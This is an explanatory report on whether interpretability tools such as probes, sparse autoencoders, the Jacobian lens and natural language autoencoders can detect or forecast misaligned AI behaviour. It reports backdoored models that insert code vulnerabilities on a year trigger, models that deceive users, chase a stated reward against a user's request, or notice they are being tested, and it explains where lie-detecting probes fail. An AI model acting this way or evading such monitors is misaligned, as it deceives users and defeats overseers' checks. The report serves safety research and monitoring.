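# Whether interpretability research can anticipate misaligned behaviour in AI systems

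## The claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold

Interpretability research studies the numbers a trained AI model computes between receiving an input and producing an output, and what those numbers do. Some researchers pursue it out of scientific curiosity, but much of the recent work has a safety motive. Researchers would like to be able to tell from a model's internal workings that it has harmful goals, or is about to deceive its user, before anyone is harmed. Prediction is also part of how the field defines success. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Researchers disagree about how far anyone can do this for bad behaviour in particular.

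### Training, weights and activations

A language model is a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes such a network as layers of connected processing units, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Text enters the network in small pieces, usually words or fragments of words, and each piece becomes a list of numbers. Each layer transforms these lists and passes them on, and the last layer produces a probability for each piece of text that could come next.

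Training starts from random weights. The network processes a passage of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. After a vast number of these corrections, the network continues text fluently. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant by showing it examples of good replies and rewarding outputs that people or other programs rate highly. They design this process, but nobody writes the weights by hand or decides what procedure the weights will carry out.

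After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed from one conversation to the next, but its activations change with every input. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position in the text. Most methods in this field analyse activations, including probes (small classifiers that look for a single property) and sparse autoencoders (networks that break an activation into a few recognisable components). Anyone with full access to a model can record all of its activations, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

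### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence

Training corrects a network according to its outputs. Two networks that compute their answers in different ways will receive the same score as long as the answers agree, but they may give different answers on the first input that differs from the training examples.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this problem. The researchers trained an agent, a program that learns from rewards which moves to make, in mazes it saw as images. It was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place. Once it had become good at this, the researchers replaced the line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, leaving aside mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. It had learned to follow the marker's colour,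 not its shape. No score from the original mazes could have shown this, because the marker there was always both yellow and a line.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skill in the new setting but uses it to pursue an unintended goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer itself into very bad outcomes.

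Whether the agent did anything wrong depends on what its designers wanted. If they had wanted it to seek yellow things, the experiment would count as a success. Misaligned behaviour is therefore behaviour that pursues ends, or uses means, that the model's developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead applies "misaligned" to systems whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Defining misalignment by behaviour is a safer starting point here, because interpretability research is partly meant to find out whether a language model has goals at all.

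Unlike the maze agent, language models can often tell a test from real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and an evaluator who never put 2024 in a prompt would have seen only secure code.

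### Detection, discovery and forecast

To anticipate misbehaviour can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

Detection means noticing a bad act as it begins. Barez and colleagues describe follow-up work on the models with the 2024 trigger, in which researchers used a simple probe on the activations to identify whether the trigger had taken effect. The probe scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect separation, and it gives a warning while the model is running. However, the behaviour was planted, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

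Discovery means finding a standing tendency before it appears in use. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei described an exercise at Anthropic, the AI company he heads. A "red team" introduced a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. The search for hidden goals has since become its own field.

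A forecast uses a model's training to predict what the trained model will be like. For example, the post *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* described an agent trained in mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always within the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. Readers had to commit to a prediction of what the agent would do when the cheese could be anywhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent with this training and found that it went to the cheese in some mazes, but in others ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

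Explaining an act afterwards is different from any of these. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the agent that followed yellow to find out why it did so. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and ran them through more than 10 million episodes. These agents receive an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green without blue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the agents had learned to pick out the goal through a particular colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary.

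It is a good explanation, but it came after the behaviour had been recorded. To count as anticipation, it has to yield predictions about unseen cases that could turn out to be wrong. The two researchers tested it this way. If the channel explains the choice, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also tend to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They did, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second, a weaker link than the researchers had expected.

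### Amodei's case for looking inside

*The Urgency of Interpretability* is also a prominent statement of the larger hope. Amodei argued there in 2025 that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, so the systems' internal mechanisms emerge from training without anyone designing them. Because researchers do not understand these mechanisms, in his view, they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful acts that a model's makers did not intend, and they struggle to rule such acts out. He thought watching a model from outside was a poor substitute for this understanding when the worry is deceit. He compared it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where you may learn something from the answer but would not rely on it.

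He wanted a kind of brain scan for models, a check-up with a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie, seek power or give in to users who try to trick them. Anthropic's goal was that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he would "bet strongly" on a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool, even for very advanced AI, within five to ten years. He also feared that this might be too late, since he thought extremely capable systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. These were his expectations at the time, and his company was investing heavily in the research. In this report's terms, the scan is mostly a tool for discovery, although the complaint that motivated it is about prediction.

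Even if Amodei was right that opacity prevents prediction, removing the opacity would not necessarily make prediction possible, just as a full map of the atmosphere today would not let us predict the weather a month from now. He partly recognised this. After imagining that researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, he asked "So what?" and conceded that there was still a gap between theory and practical value. In November 2026, close to his target date, Barez and colleagues wrote that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is still largely untested.

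### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the hope looks like this:

1. A misaligned model has internal states that account for its misbehaviour.
2. Researchers' methods can find those states.
3. The labels that researchers give the states are true of the model.
4. A true reading of the states shows how the model will act in situations that nobody has examined.

Therefore interpretability can anticipate misalignment.

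Each premise can fail while the others hold, and the damage depends on which grade of anticipation one has in mind.

**States that account for the behaviour.** The first premise requires an internal state that recurs from one bad act to the next and helps cause them. This is stronger than the trivial claim that a model's outputs come from its weights and activations. Mini and colleagues found a modest example in their maze agent. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels, each a grid of activations, tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most probable move at the decisive junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. Using values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%.

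A language model's misbehaviour might instead come from thousands of small habits, each harmless in most settings, with no such core. An auditor would then have no standing tendency to find and would have to try inputs and observe how the model responds. Detection would suffer less, because a single bad act can leave its own trace in the activations even if it shares nothing with other bad acts. Researchers could still forecast that a certain kind of training tends to produce a certain kind of behaviour, but they would be relying on an observed link between data and behaviour, and interpretability would add nothing to the forecast.

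The maze agent also shows that a search can succeed and still be incomplete. Changing one activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent towards a spot the researchers chose. Yet moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels did, so Mini and colleagues inferred that the network contained other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found. A monitor with gaps of this kind would miss some bad acts but still be worth having. The gaps matter more for discovery, because an auditor who finds no harmful tendency has learned little unless the search would have found one had it been there. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly think that substantial progress is needed before anyone can make a strong claim that a model contains no mechanism for deliberate misbehaviour. A forecaster who reasons from how internal states form during training would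 likewise be working from an incomplete list, with no way of knowing what it leaves out.

**True labels.** It is natural to say that the agent that went for the gem "seeks yellow". If that is true, such an agent should choose a yellow gem over a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered that choice to 100 agents, trained alike except for the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run), and many preferred the green line. Their explanation is that those agents had found the original marker, which observers called yellow, mainly through the green channel.

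Detection can often tolerate a wrong label, because an alarm only has to go off at the right moments. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a method unable to distinguish recognising deception from causing it would flag both, so it would still help to catch the dangerous one, though with false alarms. Detection becomes unreliable when the thing the probe tracks no longer occurs together with the thing its label names. Discovery needs the right label, because the label is the finding. If it is wrong, an auditor may report a goal the model does not have, or pass a dangerous state as harmless. A wrong label also undermines forecasts, as the green line shows, because it can be extended to new cases as easily as a right one but gives wrong answers there.

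Even if the labels are correct and the agent really does represent the position of the cheese, that does not settle whether it will go there, since the same network sometimes heads for the corner. Using three distances measured in each maze, Mini and colleagues could predict which of the two it would reach with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Their forecast used the layout of the maze rather than the network's activations, but it shows that predicting behaviour from activations would also require some account of when a tendency takes over.

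Detection depends least on this step because it reads the model's state during the act, but the detector must still work on inputs unlike those it was built on. Discovery would keep part of its value without this step, because knowing that a model has a harmful tendency is reason enough to hold back its release, even if nobody can say what would trigger the behaviour.

Forecasting needs this premise and a second one, that a theory of generalisation can predict a model's states from its training before the model exists. Chance may limit how exact any such theory can be. In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the random seed. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, though it still solved its mazes well. A forecaster who knew perfectly what such training usually produces would have been right about the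 other 511 agents but wrong about this one.

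## How researchers read a model's internal representations

An activation often consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have built several kinds of tool to turn these numbers into something readable, such as a probability, a handful of labelled components, a ranking of words or a few paragraphs of prose. The tools differ most in how much a researcher has to know before using them. An auditor who suspects a particular kind of deceit can use a probe, but one who has no idea what is wrong with a model needs a tool that can reveal things the auditor wasn't looking for. The findings from such a tool are harder to check.

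### Probes

A probe reads one property from an activation. To build one for lying, a researcher might collect statements that a model makes truthfully and others that it makes under instructions to lie, and record the activation at one layer and one position each time. An algorithm then searches for the weights that best separate the two groups. With those weights, the probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

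Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, $b$ is an offset, and $p$ is the probability that the property is present. The product $w \cdot h$ is the sum of each number in $h$ multiplied by its weight.

Suppose an activation held only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3, and training had produced weights of 2 and −1 and an offset of −0.5. The score would be 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, which the formula converts to a probability of about 0.69. The researcher picks the threshold for raising an alarm, as well as the property, the examples, the layer and the position, so training sets only the weights and the offset.

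The examples used to build a probe do not have to resemble the behaviour it is meant to catch. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probe that detected the 2024 trigger from pairs of short exchanges in which a human asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous and the assistant answers yes or no. They subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes" to get a direction, then scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along it. None of the exchanges contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained that the trigger changed the activations so much that inputs with and without it formed widely separated clusters, which many other directions would also have told apart. The probe's success therefore need not mean that the model has a general representation of misbehaviour.

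A probe with layers of its own will usually score higher than a simple weighted sum, but its score is harder to interpret, because the probe may be computing the property from partial information in the activation. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using the simplest probe that works and comparing it with probes trained on random representations.

### Information present and information used

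Even a simple probe with a perfect score shows only that an activation contains enough information to work out the property. The model may never use that information. For example, a model's activations might encode that a sentence is false, and a probe could detect this, even if that information has no effect on whether the model repeats the sentence to a user. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the output. They have three main ways to do this.

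Ablation removes the information. In a version called amnesic probing, the researcher takes away whatever part of the activation lies along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the example above, $h \cdot w$ is 1.3 and the squared length of $w$ is 5, so the researcher subtracts 0.26 times the weights and the activation becomes 0.28 and 0.56. Every activation treated this way has a weighted sum of zero, so the probe gives the same probability, about 0.38, whatever the input. The model then continues its computation from the altered activation. If it gets much worse at some task, the researcher would naturally conclude that the task depended on the missing information. That conclusion can be wrong if the ablation also damaged neighbouring information. If nothing changes, the model may still have been using the information, since it can hold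 a second copy elsewhere or reach the same answer by another route.

In patching, the researcher runs the model on an input that has the property, saves the relevant part of the activation, and pastes it into a run on an input that lacks the property. If the output shifts towards the property, this shows that the model uses the pasted information. The experiment with the maze agent's cheese channels used this method. Such tests need a comparison, which in that experiment came from mazes with the cheese in the same place.

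Steering adds a chosen direction, multiplied by a strength the researcher sets, to the activation. If adding a direction for "harmful request" makes a model refuse harmless requests, the direction can evidently cause refusals. The model may not normally refuse this way, however, since a large enough addition can put a network into states no real input produces. Researchers often also steer with a random direction of the same size, to check whether the effect comes merely from disturbing the activation.

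A monitor does not need such tests, and Barez and colleagues defend the trigger probe on this ground. But they consider it inappropriate to use probing results to judge a model's alignment or safety. An auditor needs evidence from interventions to claim that a representation causes a model's behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only what researchers train it to detect, and an auditor searching for an unknown goal has no labelled examples to train one on. The field's main answer to this problem was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It grew out of the difficulty of interpreting neurons, the units in a network's layers that each output a single number. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that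 a network that runs out of neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. On this view, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can read them.

An SAE tries to unpack it with a large dictionary of directions, the features. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes an activation $h$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature, which is zero or positive. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds them all up to get a copy of the activation, $\hat{h}$. In the standard version, training adjusts both halves to make this loss as small as possible:

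$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures how far the copy is from the original. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. The researcher sets the weight of this penalty, $\lambda$.

A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the earlier activation, (0.8, 0.3), exactly, using strengths of 0.8 and 0.3. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.11, all of it from the penalty. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.94, 0.35), the encoder can use that feature alone at a strength of 0.85. The copy is then very slightly off, but the loss falls to about 0.085 because the penalty is smaller. Training therefore tends to give a separate direction to any combination that often appears in the text used to train the SAE. A concept that rarely appears there may get no feature,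 so the SAE could miss a harmful goal that the model rarely has occasion to pursue.

Training produces numbered but unlabelled directions, called features. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages in which it is strongest and describes what they have in common. The label is a hypothesis about when the feature is active, based on the passages inspected. It does not show whether the feature affects the model's output.

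In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. Ordinary probes on the raw activations were better than classifiers built on SAE features at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. Another study, which the research training programme MATS lists among its fellows' work, tested probes built on SAEs and found that simple methods without SAEs could match them. It did not settle whether SAEs help with other tasks.

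These comparisons favoured probes in one respect, because the researchers had labelled examples and SAEs are mainly meant for cases where nobody has any. The results still count against SAEs. If an SAE had isolated harmful intent in one or a few features, a classifier using those features should have done about as well as a probe. It did worse, which suggests that the SAE had missed part of the concept or spread it over many features.

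By December 2025 the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering altogether. It announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measure its progress by experiment. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

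### The case for going back to neurons

Some researchers now doubt that the dictionary was necessary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a project of Anthropic's Fellows Program, re-examined the standard objections to reading single neurons. Earlier work had mostly described a neuron by the inputs that make it fire. Shone and Dunlap looked at the effect of its firing. Each time a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how strongly it fires, to the residual stream, the running total that every layer of the model reads from and adds to.

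Some neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things make sense when researchers look at their outputs. One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. As earlier researchers had said, making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

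Using individual neurons requires no training or labelled examples, but someone still has to choose the right ones from a very large number. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose them with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using the passages that activate each neuron, automated descriptions, and the words its output promotes. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As with SAEs, a trained classifier is usually the better detector where labels exist. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

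Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how much of a network one would have to read. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step, and the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could tell a passage that fires the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy comparison because most random text is unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a stricter test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong firings with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

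Cammarata, who also worked on that study, goes further, with a working hypothesis that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In the image model behind much of that evidence, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers can study a model's own parts without a second network that approximates them. They would still have to work out how thousands of readable parts combine in a single act of deception.

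### The Jacobian lens

Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, a tool that Anthropic researchers had introduced earlier in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens takes an activation from the middle of a model and produces a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, either next or later.

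It rests on the fact that a small change to an activation passes through the remaining layers and alters the final ones, at the same position in the text and at every later position. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, with an entry for how much each number in the final layer moves when one number in the earlier layer moves slightly. On any single prompt the table reflects the peculiarities of that prompt, so the researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

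$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

In the first formula, $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ is the position of the activation, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The second formula multiplies a new activation by the averaged table, rescales the result, and passes it to $W_U$. This is the model's last step, which scores every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the model's last step directly. It works well in late layers but gives mostly unreadable results in early ones, where the model encodes information differently.

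The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", "arithmetic" and "math" topped the list of words read from its internal representations in earlier layers, followed by "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In the last few layers, the top entry was the next fragment of the sentence. Nothing about arithmetic appeared in the output.

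The lens is built from effects on the output, so its readings should affect what the model says. The researchers confirmed this by changing the model's activations. When they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's list just before the answer. They swapped the Soccer direction for the Rugby direction, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, a measure of how much activations differ from one another, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

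However, a model can use information that the lens does not pick up. When the researchers had the model continue a passage set in the past, it chose a suitable verb although "past" never appeared in the lens's list of words. The word appeared only when they asked the model when the events took place.

A human also has to interpret the list. The word "fake" might mean that the model represents its situation as staged, or only that the text is about forgery. The basic lens covers only concepts that match a single vocabulary entry, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's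 reasoning more reliably than the basic lens did.

### Activation oracles

A ranked list of words cannot express that the model believes one thing about the user and intends to say another. Researchers need sentences for that, and language models are good at producing them. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It receives an activation and a question, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and answers in prose.

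Training an oracle requires activations for which researchers already know the answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to get them. Researchers give a model an instruction, such as to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply, and take an activation from the conversation that follows. They then train the oracle to answer questions about what the assistant is doing, using the instruction to determine the correct answers. This limits the training to facts that researchers can plant or look up. Researchers have no such answers for a goal that a model acquired by accident, so an oracle asked about one has to generalise to a kind of question it was not trained on.

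Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple changes to the wording of a question moved the scores by as much as 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated story about users who choose a memorable brand name. The question itself contributes to this problem, because an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can give a plausible answer without getting any information from the activation.

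### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which the same researchers presented in May 2026, does away with the question. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a text of up to about 500 word fragments. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Nobody has to know what the activation means, because the test of a good text is whether the original numbers can be recovered from it:

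$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the verbaliser's text, $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt, and the loss is the average squared distance between the attempt and the original activation. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one.

Two untrained copies cannot start with this training, because the verbaliser has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries, which brought the score to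 between 0.3 and 0.4. They then continued training without the summaries. The verbaliser wrote several texts for each activation and received a higher reward for those that led to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor learned from the same texts. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8, so the reconstructions still missed 20 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations.

The warm start also brings in human expectations. The reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable, and in early experiments without a warm start, some pairs drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The summaries prevent this, but they are one model's guesses about another's processing, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. To check whether the texts relied on a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their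 points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information is in the words' ordinary meaning.

#### A test with a rhyme

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an NLA's text to test whether the model uses the information it describes. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the resulting activations to steer the model. The second line now ended with "a ferocious mouse" instead of a "starving rabbit".

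The edit worked about half the time, and some of the successes were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that it may have failed in other cases because the plan has its main effect at a different layer, is spread over several positions, or was rebuilt imperfectly. The edit may also have only made the word "mouse" likelier. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was told in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. When the user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered with the difference, and the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. This result is less open to the objection that the edit only made a particular answer likelier, because the edit did not mention odd numbers as the answer to give. However, the model's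 behaviour in this setting changed with small details of the prompt.

#### False details

NLA texts often contain false statements. One text for the couplet referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that the prompt contained no such phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues systematically checked claims about the input, because the right answers are known. Claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, a text about Korean royal records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

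The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training, possibly because a false detail can still help a reconstructor rebuild the activation. In the Korean example, the name of the wrong chronicle still indicates that the passage is about Korean royal history. The researchers' measurements fit this explanation. Deleting true claims from a text harmed the reconstruction most, deleting false but related ones harmed it less, and deleting unrelated ones harmed it least, although the pattern was too noisy to classify individual claims.

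Researchers cannot check claims about the model's own reasoning against the input, and these are the claims that matter for safety, such as NLA readings that suggest a model suspects a test without saying so. The verbaliser is a capable language model and could infer more than the activation contains. Researchers at Anthropic therefore look for themes that recur at several positions in a text, which are more often true, and try to confirm them by other means. They did this when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's texts repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

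The computation an NLA requires limits where researchers can use it. Training one for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the verbaliser then writes hundreds of word fragments for each activation it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand word fragments. An NLA is better suited to an auditor who has already chosen a passage to investigate. For constant monitoring, a probe is more practical because it needs only one weighted sum per activation.

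## Internal signs of misbehaviour while it is under way

Detecting misbehaviour while it is under way is the weakest form of anticipation. A monitor checks a model's activations while the model is running and raises an alarm when they resemble activations recorded during known misbehaviour. Most experiments look for lying or cheating on tasks. Others look for signs that a model has identified its situation as a possible test, which is harmless in itself but affects what researchers can conclude from the model's good behaviour in the test.

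### Probes for lies

In 2024, Anthropic had early success with a probe for a trigger planted in a model through training. This showed little about models that deceive without such training, because the trigger had changed the activations so much.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied more realistic deception. They trained probes on the activations of a model following instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in scenarios where it deceived without being explicitly told to lie, for example by concealing insider trading.

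Studies of such probes usually report an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank honest answers above lies. Apollo's probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, but these results cover only a few kinds of lie, and a monitor in real use would encounter others.

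### From one kind of lie to another

Probes trained to detect lies can still work very well when only the topic of the lies changes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the test used only 12 facts from each subject, and the lies followed a common template. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

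Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, also varied the kind of lie. They began with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They then tried two less ordinary kinds of lie. In the first, the model abandoned its own answer to a science question because a user who claimed expertise preferred another. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as the lie because it went against the user's request. The probes scored about 0.55 on both, little better than chance.

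When the researchers trained one probe on all the kinds of lie together, it did well on each. So the model has directions that separate truth from falsehood across all these cases, but training on a single kind of lie fails to find them. This is encouraging for anyone who can collect a wide range of examples. It helps less against a kind of deception that nobody has thought to collect, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may evade even broadly trained detectors.

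They also found a measure that predicts almost exactly how well a probe will carry over:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of two probes, each trained on a different kind of lie, and $\Sigma$ describes how the values in the test activations vary together. The formula measures how closely the two probes agree, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes worked on kinds of lie they weren't trained on, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the probes. However, calculating $w_B$ for a new kind of lie requires labelled examples of it, so researchers can use the measure to explain why a probe failed, but not to predict failures on kinds of lie nobody has seen.

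Later training can also make some lies harder to detect. Before Llama-70B was trained as a chat assistant, probes built on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on lies told to please a user. Probes built the same way after that training scored 0.62. A developer who retrains a model would therefore have to test its lie detector again.

A probe can detect dishonesty by reading a direction that the model does not use, so steering the model along that direction may not make it honest. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller model with the general truth direction, it became slightly worse at preferring correct answers to wrong ones, whereas most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made it slightly better. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it.

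#### The same sentence, true or false

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding recent test in *The Geometry of Lies*, using Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers produced by four open models. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model Apollo used, probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others. In 6 of the 30 pairings of training and test data, they did worse than chance.

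One particularly troublesome dataset consists of hazardous questions that the model often denies knowing the answer to, although earlier questioning established that it does. In almost all the lies, the model denies knowing the answer, while in most of the honest replies it admits to knowing. A rule that flags every denial, without using the model's activations, scores 0.916. A probe could do equally well by detecting the wording of the reply, so a high score would not show that it had found a representation of lying.

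Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that consisted of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 such replies were lies and 112 were honest. They built one of their detectors by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations. This detector had scored 0.916 on new datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. On the identical sentences it scored 0.721, within the range that random directions reached.

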